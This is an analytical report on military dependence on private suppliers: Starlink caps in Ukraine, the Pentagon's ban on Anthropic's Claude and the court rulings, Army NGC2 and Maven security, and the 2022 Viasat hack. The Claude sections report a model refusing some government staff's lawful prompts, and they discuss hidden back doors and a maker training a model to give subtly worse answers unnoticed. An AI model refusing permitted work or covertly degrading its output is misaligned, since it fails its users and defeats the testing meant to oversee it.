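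The restrictions seem to have seriously hampered strikes behind the front in November. *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) cites two anonymous military sources who described heavy drone losses and cancelled missions. One named the FP-2, a drone with a range of up to 700 kilometres that can carry 200 kilograms. Both sources had reason to stress the harm, but their account fits what other units reported in October. A soldier near Kupiansk, whom Cook identifies only as Yehor, said the restrictions "cost us very valuable time".

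Trishkin says drones on ordinary Starlink used to lose their connection near the Russian border and then switch to alternatives such as mobile networks, using Russian SIM cards. This may be enough for a strike drone on a long flight, but an interceptor in the last seconds of a chase has little time to switch. This is one reason armed forces want drones that can finish a flight on their own.

### Who ordered the cap

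The cap came during a dispute over Ukraine's strikes on Russian oil refineries. Washington wanted the strikes to stop, and Trump blamed them for high fuel prices before the November midterm elections. On 13 October Zelensky said that the Trump administration had threatened to stop sharing intelligence unless the strikes ended. Ravid reports that Zelensky saw the cap as retaliation by Trump and Musk. The timing makes political pressure plausible but does not show who applied it.

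Musk first responded that the US military, and ultimately the president, decided any limits on Starshield. Reuters reported on 15 October that Defense Department leaders had received a message that Ukraine's Starshield service needed to be slowed. Its sources, two US officials and a Western one, said the order came from inside the White House but did not say who gave it. A senior Ukrainian official said Kyiv had been told the same.

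The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). A senior US official denied that the president had made any such request, and the White House did not answer when Reuters asked whether anyone else at the White House had made one. Trump said on 16 October that he had not ordered the restrictions and did not know who had.

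Other reports traced the limits to Musk. The Telegraph's sources said he had proposed the slowdown to Trump, and one of them said Trump agreed. On 20 October the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the limits, causing confusion inside the administration. According to Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine's military Starlink service?* (2026), some officials told the Journal that Musk had acted alone, while another source said he had first spoken to several senior officials, including Trump. As the uproar grew, SpaceX approached the White House to agree on a statement that the two had coordinated. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* also cites people familiar with the matter who said the decision was Musk's.

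These reports may be less contradictory than they look, since Musk could have proposed the cap and somebody in the White House could have approved it and told the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, however, denied that the Pentagon had any part in this. According to h.ua's *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті* (2026), he said on 20 October that Washington had not ordered limits, altered Starshield or cancelled it, and that the provider was entitled to make such decisions under its terms of service. But Vice President JD Vance hinted that Musk and the White House had coordinated.

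US officials told the Wall Street Journal that Trump had phoned Musk and urged him to ease the limits, according to Raw Story's *Trump privately raged at Elon Musk amid mounting Starlink backlash* (2026). That call may have ended the first cap, but Trump denied having spoken to Musk.

On 24 October, after the speeds had returned, Musk acknowledged that SpaceX had throttled Starlink in Ukraine (CBS News, *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service*). He wrote that Ukraine's military had broken the terms of a civilian service by using it for offensive strikes, and added, "That loophole was closed last week" (KSL, *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed restriction*). He still maintained that the government controlled whatever had changed in Starshield.

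His admission is therefore narrower than the headlines suggest. It does not explain why Starshield links failed. An objection to offensive strikes is also not a reason to stop interceptors, although a speed limit applies to both.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 17 October that Ukraine's terminals did not have access to the Starshield package at that time. If so, SpaceX's civilian rules would have applied to them, and Musk and Hegseth could each truthfully deny having limited Starshield. Somebody would still have had to withdraw the package, and neither man has said who did. This explanation is conjecture, but it shows that the limits on a terminal can depend on which service it is using at the time.

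SpaceX gave Kyiv a different explanation for the November cap. Zelensky said the company denied that any restrictions were in place and blamed "some kind of technical issue", but he did not believe this. Ukrainian officials suggested to the Financial Times that Washington might be applying pressure during talks with Russia in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November.

Most likely, SpaceX applied both caps deliberately, with Musk personally involved in October. An accident is possible, since a mistaken setting could also follow the boundary of occupied territory. But the cap returned at the same speed as before and was still in place about three weeks later, and a provider that knowingly leaves such a mistake in place for weeks has in effect chosen it. It is unclear whether the White House asked for the October cap, approved it or merely learned of it.

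Ukraine could not tell from its own equipment who had changed the setting. Its soldiers noticed the change at once and measured it well, but the record of who made it is presumably in the United States. Zelensky said in late November that SpaceX was technically responsible and that he did not know who had made the political decision. NATO could not tell either, according to Vivdych. An intruder inside SpaceX's network could have imposed the same limit, and Ukrainian pilots would have seen the same frozen screens.

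Ukraine also could not lift the cap on its own. Its defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, credited the October restoration to "direct dialogue" and diplomacy with Washington. Some of the pressure has come from Congress, where Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, announced an investigation into the Pentagon's role within days of the first cap. In November, Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, threatened to block funding for SpaceX. They have a better chance than Kyiv of obtaining SpaceX's records.

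## Claude on Pentagon networks and its maker's power to change it

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a family of AI models from the American company Anthropic, since 2024. A copy on a Pentagon network needs no live link to Anthropic, so the company cannot slow it down or cut it off the way SpaceX can limit a Starlink terminal. In March 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, nevertheless ordered Claude off its systems, partly because officials feared that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a war. Two federal courts have since ruled on the ban, one in favour of Anthropic and the other in favour of the department. The reason for the ruling in the department's favour would apply to almost any supplier of AI.

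### How a commercial model runs on a closed network

A large language model consists of a file of weights and a program that uses them to turn a prompt into a reply. Most people use these models over the internet, on servers that the maker or a cloud partner controls. The maker can then replace the model overnight, block certain requests or close an account.

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic hands the finished model to the department or a main contractor and has no further part in deployment. It cannot read military users' prompts, change the weights or shut the model down. The government's lawyers did not dispute this.

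To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces the old one entirely, whereas engineers can fix ordinary software by changing a few lines of code. The cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before anyone may use it for real work. Testers give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results and with the answers people would give. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

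A model installed this way would keep working without Anthropic as long as somebody kept the servers running. If a new version turned out badly, the department could presumably go back to the previous one, provided it had kept a copy and the right to use it. Noticing a bad version is harder, because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts.

Most of Anthropic's usual means of restricting Claude have little effect on a closed network. On the commercial service, automatic safeguards look for harmful use and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company's usage policy forbids certain applications, but this is a contract term that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

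The results of training, by contrast, are in the weights and go wherever the model goes. Judge Gregory Katsas writes in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping with certain tasks, such as making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles about matters such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy.

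### From contract talks to a ban

The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's terms at first. According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, the company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for military customers let them analyse foreign intelligence and even conduct offensive cyber operations. The policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model might identify a target, decide that it met the conditions for attack and launch the weapon by itself.

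The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Hegseth made this a general policy on 9 January 2026. His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, requires an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. It also calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. If the department follows this rule, it would adopt new versions often, with little time to examine what the supplier has trained into them.

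Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic did not believe that Claude could yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It also thought that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

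The distrust grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company did not object to this use of Claude.

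On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he said, the department would declare it a supply chain risk, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls this step unprecedented. Hegseth relied on two separate procurement laws, so two courts heard the dispute.

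### Removing Claude

Days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products to be removed from all the department's systems within 180 days, by early September, and extended the ban to defence contractors. Civilian agencies moved much faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week.

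Blocking access to Claude is easier than finding and replacing everything that depends on it. On 2 March the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", according to the Northern District of California court, which suggests that the department did not yet know what relied on Claude. The Pentagon had a larger task, because some of its contractors supply products that contain Claude and others have used it to create products. A contractor can replace a built-in model and retest the product, but nobody can remove Claude's contribution from finished code.

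Hegseth also said that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months, so military users would be relying on a model the department had just called a threat. Meanwhile, parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest work. In April the company announced that it would deploy a model called Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, and Lin cites press reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

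Lin took this as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. It also suggests that a security agency is reluctant to go without a leading model, even when its own department has banned the supplier.

### The fear of a wartime shutdown

The department's case rested on a four-page memorandum that Michael completed on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the model might contain hidden biases or back doors.

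Anthropic replied that it has no back door and no remote kill switch, and the evidence favours its account. Lin found nothing in the government's file to explain how Anthropic could reach a model after delivery. The government's lawyers eventually dropped the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The technical evidence came from Anthropic, but the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems, so they were well placed to contradict it.

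Michael also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. This cannot happen to an installed model, because its weights stay fixed. Engineers often use the word differently, to mean that a model becomes less accurate as the world changes after its training. A model that learned about an enemy's equipment in 2025 might misjudge it in 2027, like an F-35 with an old mission data file. Refusing new versions would make this kind of drift worse.

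Michael had a stronger argument about permission. In a court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. That would be unworkable during an attack. But the restriction was only a contract term, so officers who went ahead without calling would have broken the contract, and Claude would have kept working unless its training led it to refuse the task.

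Anthropic and the Pentagon were each protecting a different part of human control. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons would have kept a person in the decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted its own officials, not a supplier, to decide how the armed forces use their tools. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, arguing that operations become uncertain when the supplier of a mission-critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

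### The California ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law before her, section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress passed the original version in 2010 because it worried about attacks through a global supply chain. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition.

Lin wrote that after the department dropped its claim about back doors, the only remaining factor specific to Anthropic was "trust". The government said it could not trust the company because it had been hostile in the press and had criticized the department's views on AI. Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found the designation arbitrary. The day after Hegseth signed it, Michael emailed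 Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

She rejected a separation-of-powers claim and stressed that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes. She said little about the risk from training, except that the department could test each model and had not explained why the tests would miss a hidden bias.

### The D.C. Circuit and the next version

The appeals court in Washington considered the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. On 25 September they ruled for the department by two votes to one.

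Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the D.C. Circuit noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the operation abroad then left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

Anthropic denied having a kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority responded by pointing to the training of each new version, so it did not need to show that Anthropic could alter a deployed model. The judges reasoned that the department must keep adopting new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic decides how each version behaves, so it can deny the department a lawful use of Claude before the model reaches a military network.

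Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argued that Hegseth had not properly considered narrower measures, such as operational controls. The majority accepted that he could make a "clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every main contractor. It also rejected the retaliation claim. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas observed that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without suffering for it, and that the department acted only when the contract talks failed.

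Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it requires deliberate subversion and deceit. In her view, the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words describe different threats.

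The two rulings are compatible. The appeals court majority said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law she applied. Her court accepted that Anthropic cannot change a deployed model, and the appeals court held that this does not settle the matter if the company will also train the next model.

### How much power training gives the maker

The route the majority described is real, though Henderson may be right about the law. A model that refuses a lawful task has failed its user, whatever its maker's motives. Something like this happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the staff's prompts. The agency needed Anthropic and its partners to fix the problem.

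The case also shows the limits of this power, because users can notice a refusal and pre-deployment tests should catch refusals of common military tasks. The Northern District of California court found no sign that the agency thought the restrictions were malicious, and noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to lift them. A model that gave plausible but worse answers to certain requests would be more dangerous, because testers and users might not notice.

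Even so, Anthropic would have to choose during training, perhaps months in advance, which requests to hamper. It would need to get the change past the department's tests without knowing what prompts soldiers would later type. It could not then adjust or cancel the change until the department accepted another version. Training therefore gives a maker broad influence over how a model behaves, but no way to intervene in a particular operation. The majority's argument does not support Michael's claim that Anthropic could change Claude in the middle of one.

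The argument also applies to every other company that trains models. Anthropic differed in having openly refused a contract term. But an "any lawful use" clause only stops a supplier from forbidding a use, and cannot guarantee that a model will perform the task, or perform it well. If Amodei is right that Claude is not reliable enough for autonomous attacks, signing the clause would not have made it more reliable.

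The department also needs new versions partly because of its own policy, the 30-day rule. It uses older software elsewhere, including on the F-35s that flew over Iran. An older language model could probably keep translating documents and summarising reports for a long time, but it might fall behind within months at defending networks against attackers who have the newest models. The majority was right about some uses but too sweeping about others. Distinguishing them would have required Hegseth to examine each use, which the majority excused him from doing.

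### What version pinning would cure

If the Pentagon pinned Claude to one version, testers could take as long as they liked to evaluate the next model and compare the two models' answers side by side. Users could also keep working during a dispute with the company, if the licence allowed it. Pinning would therefore remove most of the risk of a supplier using new versions as leverage.

Like any pinned software, a pinned model would keep its existing faults, including unwanted refusals and weaknesses that an enemy had learned to exploit. Anthropic replaces Claude models whole, so the department could not accept a repair without also accepting everything else that had changed in training.

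The company that hosts a pinned model could still change Claude's answers without touching the weights, by altering the surrounding program or the standing instructions that the program adds to each prompt. The department would have to pin and check both the program and the instructions as well.

The Pentagon could escape some of these limits by training its own copy of Claude further. It would need access to the weights, skilled staff and the legal right to modify the model. In August 2025, the department published a guide to acquiring such intellectual property rights. Within five months, the department was in a dispute with Anthropic, which Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues exposed a conflict in the department's strategy. A right to modify the model would address the majority's concern more directly than an "any lawful use" clause, though every modification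 could introduce new faults.

### Changing suppliers

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto. Within hours of the break, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei, who was not a neutral judge, dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. But if the deal included such a layer, the department had again accepted some safeguards on the model it was buying.

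The maker's training would also shape any replacement model. Switching suppliers gives the Pentagon a company that has accepted its terms, which is worth something, but the department still has to trust a model whose training it cannot check by reading the weights. Using several suppliers would help more, because no single company could hold up an operation by refusing to deliver, and users could compare the models' answers. Contractors would have to build their products so that one model could replace another.

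The ban may also make suppliers less candid. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, calls the decision troubling and warns of uncertainty for contractors. A company that fears a ban has a reason to keep quiet about what its model cannot safely do, even though commanders need to know those limits. The department could reduce the danger by rewarding suppliers that disclose them, but its dispute with Anthropic has given suppliers reason to expect punishment instead.

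### The appeals

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

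The California judgment has removed one of the two designations, but the other still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. The appeals could last for years. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to take Claude back, since Anthropic accepts in its brief that the Pentagon may choose its contractors.

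## The US Army's command network and the software it could not check

Some military staff used Claude inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find and strike targets. Maven is a command system that gathers reports from soldiers, drones and satellites, combines them on a shared map and passes orders back to units. The US Army is building another command system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), with Palantir and the weapons and software company Anduril. In September 2025 an Army technology official rated the prototype "very high risk" because the Army could not see what users were doing in it or verify that its software was secure.

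### How a false map misdirects a genuine order

Officers call the shared map a common operating picture. It shows where enemy and friendly units are and what the ground is like. A division commander sees very little of the battlefield in person and relies mostly on this map and radio reports from subordinates to make decisions.

Suppose an intruder deletes the symbol for a friendly platoon. An artillery officer sees enemy vehicles in an area that looks clear of friendly troops and orders the guns to fire. The order is genuine and the guns work as designed, but the shells land on the platoon. The officer could have withheld the order or stopped the guns at any point, but had no reason to do either.

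A large deception would probably fail, because troops on the spot would contradict it over the radio. Smaller changes are harder to catch. Real reports often arrive late or give the wrong location, so a staff that found one unit in the wrong place would probably blame ordinary confusion. An intruder who waited for the right moment might need only a few minutes of false information.

### What the Army is building

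GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes NGC2 as four layers. Soldiers use the applications, which draw on a common data layer. Below these are an infrastructure layer of servers and cloud computing, and a transport layer of radios and satellite links. The data layer is the most attractive target for anyone who wants to mislead a whole division, because a false entry there can reach every application that reads it.

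Anduril won a $100 million contract in 2025 to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Eight weeks later, the company had a version working in a field test. Soldiers in Colorado then used it to fire 26 live howitzer missions. Anduril said these soldiers fired within seconds, while crews on the older system struggled with delays. Lockheed Martin built a second prototype for another division.

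### The September 2025 memo

Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed the memo on 5 September. Chiulli was also the prototype's authorizing official, who decides whether a system is secure enough to operate. Pomerleau first reported the story for Breaking Defense in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Reuters then also obtained the memo, and BNN Bloomberg published the Reuters report as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025).

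According to Reuters, Chiulli found that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or duties. An enemy who stole one soldier's login could have read everything on the system. The prototype also kept no log of what users did, so the Army could not have spotted a spy through unusual searches or worked out afterwards what the spy had taken.

The third problem was that the prototype was running other companies' software whose security the Army had not assessed. One application had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Automated scans usually produce many findings that turn out to be harmless, so an attacker did not necessarily have hundreds of ways in, but nobody in the Army knew how many there were.

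Chiulli concluded that the Army had to treat the whole system as very high risk because of the likelihood of an adversary gaining "persistent undetectable access". Neither report mentions an actual intrusion, but without logs the Army would have struggled to find one.

Chiulli also blamed the way the Army was running the project. The memo, as quoted by Pomerleau, describes "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". Federal agencies normally need a formal approval, called an Authorization to Operate, before they use software. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) reports complaints that the approval process is slow, duplicative and ineffective. A team that had to show results in weeks could easily see the process as an obstacle.

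### What the Army and the companies said they fixed

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". That may well be true, but it does not address the memo's concerns, which were about access and logging across the whole system and about other companies' applications.

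Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the assessment had helped the Army and its supplier sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and mitigate them. Army officials said these measures allowed an exercise on 15 September to go ahead without delay, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*. Garciga also said most problems took days or weeks to resolve and one application still needed work, according to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a digest of other outlets' coverage.

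The exercise took place ten days after Chiulli signed the memo. Engineers could plausibly have restricted accounts and switched on logging in that time, but working through more than 600 possible flaws in other companies' code normally takes longer. All the assurances came from people who wanted the programme to continue, so the controls the Army showed reporters the next summer are better evidence.

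### The programme in 2026

By August 2026 NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Joe Welch, the official in charge of modernising the Army's command systems, said every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Other officials said security teams keep scanning the software afterwards, and that the Army has turned away vendors that could not meet its requirements.

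Onebrief's *Foundation for Modern Mission Command* says the supplier tested its planning software by analysing the code and by probing the running program. Independent reviewers then checked the results before the authorizing official approved the software. Onebrief has an interest in making the process sound rigorous, but its account agrees with Welch's. These tests are good at finding careless mistakes. They are much less likely to find a flaw that a skilled programmer has deliberately hidden, and they cannot show whether a report entered by a soldier or sensor is true.

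The Army can also now see more of what happens on the network than in September 2025, when Chiulli wrote that it lacked this kind of visibility. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators looked into it. Automatic quarantine also creates a risk, because an intruder who learned what triggers it could use it to remove a healthy application during a battle.

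In July, about 10,000 soldiers tried the system in the Mojave Desert. Some temporarily lost access to parts of it because of poor connections. Others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their new tablets. The hardware overheated, and soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). Senior leaders still called the test a success.

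It is less clear how well a division could fight with NGC2 if an enemy cut its links. The Army intends the infrastructure layer to work with or without the cloud. Early in 2026, its test command judged the radios and satellite links resilient, but noted that the exercise had not fully stressed them. The command planned to examine the system's vulnerabilities at later events, along with how the data layer and the cloud work together when communications are jammed or intermittent.

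The Army is expanding the system anyway. In June it chose Anduril over Lockheed Martin to lead the common data layer, which runs on Anduril's Lattice software. In October it gave Anduril a five-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion, starting with I Corps, which commands four divisions in the Pacific. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Army also awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build applications. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO found that it had neither a schedule of which units would get the system each year nor an estimate of the system's lifetime cost.

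Anduril says no single company should control all of the Army's command software, and argues that a common data layer lets the Army add other companies' products without rebuilding everything. The Army benefits because it can replace a poor application, but replacing the data layer would be much harder, since every application would have to work with the new one.

### How far the Pentagon relies on Maven

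Maven, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to find objects in drone video, is already in wide use. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes how it works today in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Computer-vision models mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box. The user selects a target, and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, ranked by factors such as distance, fuel and time. The user then picks an option, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen. In 2024, the version used by the US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources.

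Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The war with Iran accounts for much of the growth. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). DefenseScoop has reported that the Marines also require units to file situation reports through an app inside Maven.

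At that pace, staff have little time to check the map against anything else. Before Maven, an analyst had to compare eight or nine separate systems. This was slow and tiring, but a false entry in one might have conflicted with the others. Maven users can still open the original video or radar data, but they do so through the same software that marked the target. An intruder who controlled that software might be able to alter both the data and the target marking.

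Stanley calls Maven "Palantir's software-as-a-service product". The supplier of such software normally runs it and updates it for all customers. Maven runs on commercial cloud infrastructure, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). In March the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven's administration move from the Pentagon's mapping agency to Stanley's office, and its security approval to the research and engineering office. Government officials therefore administer the system and can refuse to approve it. Palantir presumably writes the updates, but public accounts do not make clear who installs them or whether anyone in government examines each one first. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to answer DefenseScoop's questions about Maven's use during the transfer. A former senior defense official,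 speaking anonymously, suspected that the rush had left "a lot of flaws" in Maven's security.

Maven may not always need a distant data centre. ExecutiveBiz's *Palantir Federal Cloud Service Forward Secures DISA Authorization* reports that the Pentagon's network agency has approved several Palantir products to run on a customer's own premises or near the front. They include Apollo, Palantir's tool for delivering software updates. Installed this way, Maven could probably keep working without Palantir, as Claude could on the Pentagon's own networks.

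### What Maven's users could do without it

Aircraft and missiles would still work if Maven failed. Commanders could go back to telephones, separate intelligence systems and slides, but they would find and strike far fewer targets. CSIS says the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what it could have managed before Maven. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven did the work of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff, which they could not have done by hand.

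Maven has also replaced older tools, "six, eight, ten" of them according to Stanley (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In the Army, it automates tasks that staffs used to do with an older program, the Command Post Computing Environment. The Army has been hurrying to teach its officers Maven, and those who learn only the new system may not know how to run a headquarters without it.

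The Pentagon has applied the lesson of its dispute with Anthropic to AI models, but not to the software that uses them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks with the company, said the department would "never again" depend on a single AI model. Palantir says its software can work with many models, so the Pentagon can replace Claude and keep Maven, but it has no comparable substitute for Maven.

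### Owning a system and being able to inspect it

The Army commissioned and paid for the NGC2 prototype and gave it to its own soldiers, yet Chiulli could not verify that the software was secure. To find out what the code did, the Army needed scan results, activity logs and people with time to read them. It got more of these by refusing to admit applications without them, which it could do without owning the applications.

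The Pentagon could inspect Maven in much the same way while continuing to rent it, but it would need a contract that gave its testers access to the code and to each update before installation. An independent assessment is much better evidence than a supplier's own statements about its security. Katherine Arrington, then performing the duties of the Pentagon's chief information officer, wrote in a memorandum on commercial technology that such statements were one part of the government's approach, and that the department was exploring independent assessments and stricter controls.

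Inspection also has limits, because a tester who finds a flaw in Maven or Lattice may still have to wait for Palantir or Anduril to repair it, unless the government has the right to change the code and engineers who understand it. Otherwise, the government's main option is to stop using the software. The Army can do that with one application out of 40, but the Pentagon could hardly suspend Maven in the middle of a war. The threat to withdraw approval therefore weakens as more units rely on a system and give up their older ones. III Armored Corps in Texas began replacing its older network with the basic layers of NGC2 in September.

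## Management servers turned against Viasat modems and Russian drones

In 2025, Chiulli worried about an unseen intruder inside the Army's command network. In February 2022, intruders had spent hours inside the network behind KA-SAT, a satellite internet service that some Ukrainian troops used. On the morning of Russia's invasion, they used the servers from which engineers managed the service's modems to disable between 40,000 and 45,000 of them in Ukraine and across Europe. The United States and the European Union later blamed Russia.

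### Who ran the network

A KA-SAT customer connects to the satellite through a small dish and a modem. The American company Viasat finished buying the satellite and its consumer business from the French operator Eutelsat in April 2021. During the handover, Eutelsat's Italian subsidiary Skylogic kept running the ground network, so Viasat's customers depended on computers that another company administered.

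According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attack affected one consumer section of the network and none of the government users whom Viasat managed directly. But Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022) reports, from contracts that Reuters reviewed, that Ukrainian military and police units got internet access through KA-SAT. Air & Space Forces Magazine also reported that the attack affected some Ukrainian military users. They had presumably bought the consumer service from a distributor, as households did.

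### From a login in Turin to modems across Europe

The intruders got in through a VPN appliance, a device that lets staff log in to a company's internal network remotely. Administrators used this one, in Turin, to reach the servers that controlled KA-SAT. Early in the evening of 23 February, someone tried several times to log in and failed. Hours later the intruders found a credential that worked, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*, an account of a 2023 talk by Mark Colaluca, Viasat's head of information security.

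In its incident report, Viasat had blamed a mistake in the appliance's configuration. Colaluca said in 2023 that the company still did not know how the intruders had first got in. It had ruled out default passwords and a previously unknown software flaw, and had considered whether an insider was involved.

The intruders moved from the VPN to management servers, where they could see how many modems were online. A few hours later they reached another server, which delivered software updates to the modems (The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*). Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher in Spain, told the journalist Andrea Valentino that nobody should be able to compromise a whole network from a single point of access. Viasat replied that it divides its network to protect different groups of users. This division protected the other customers, but the intruders could send commands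 to almost anything in the consumer section.

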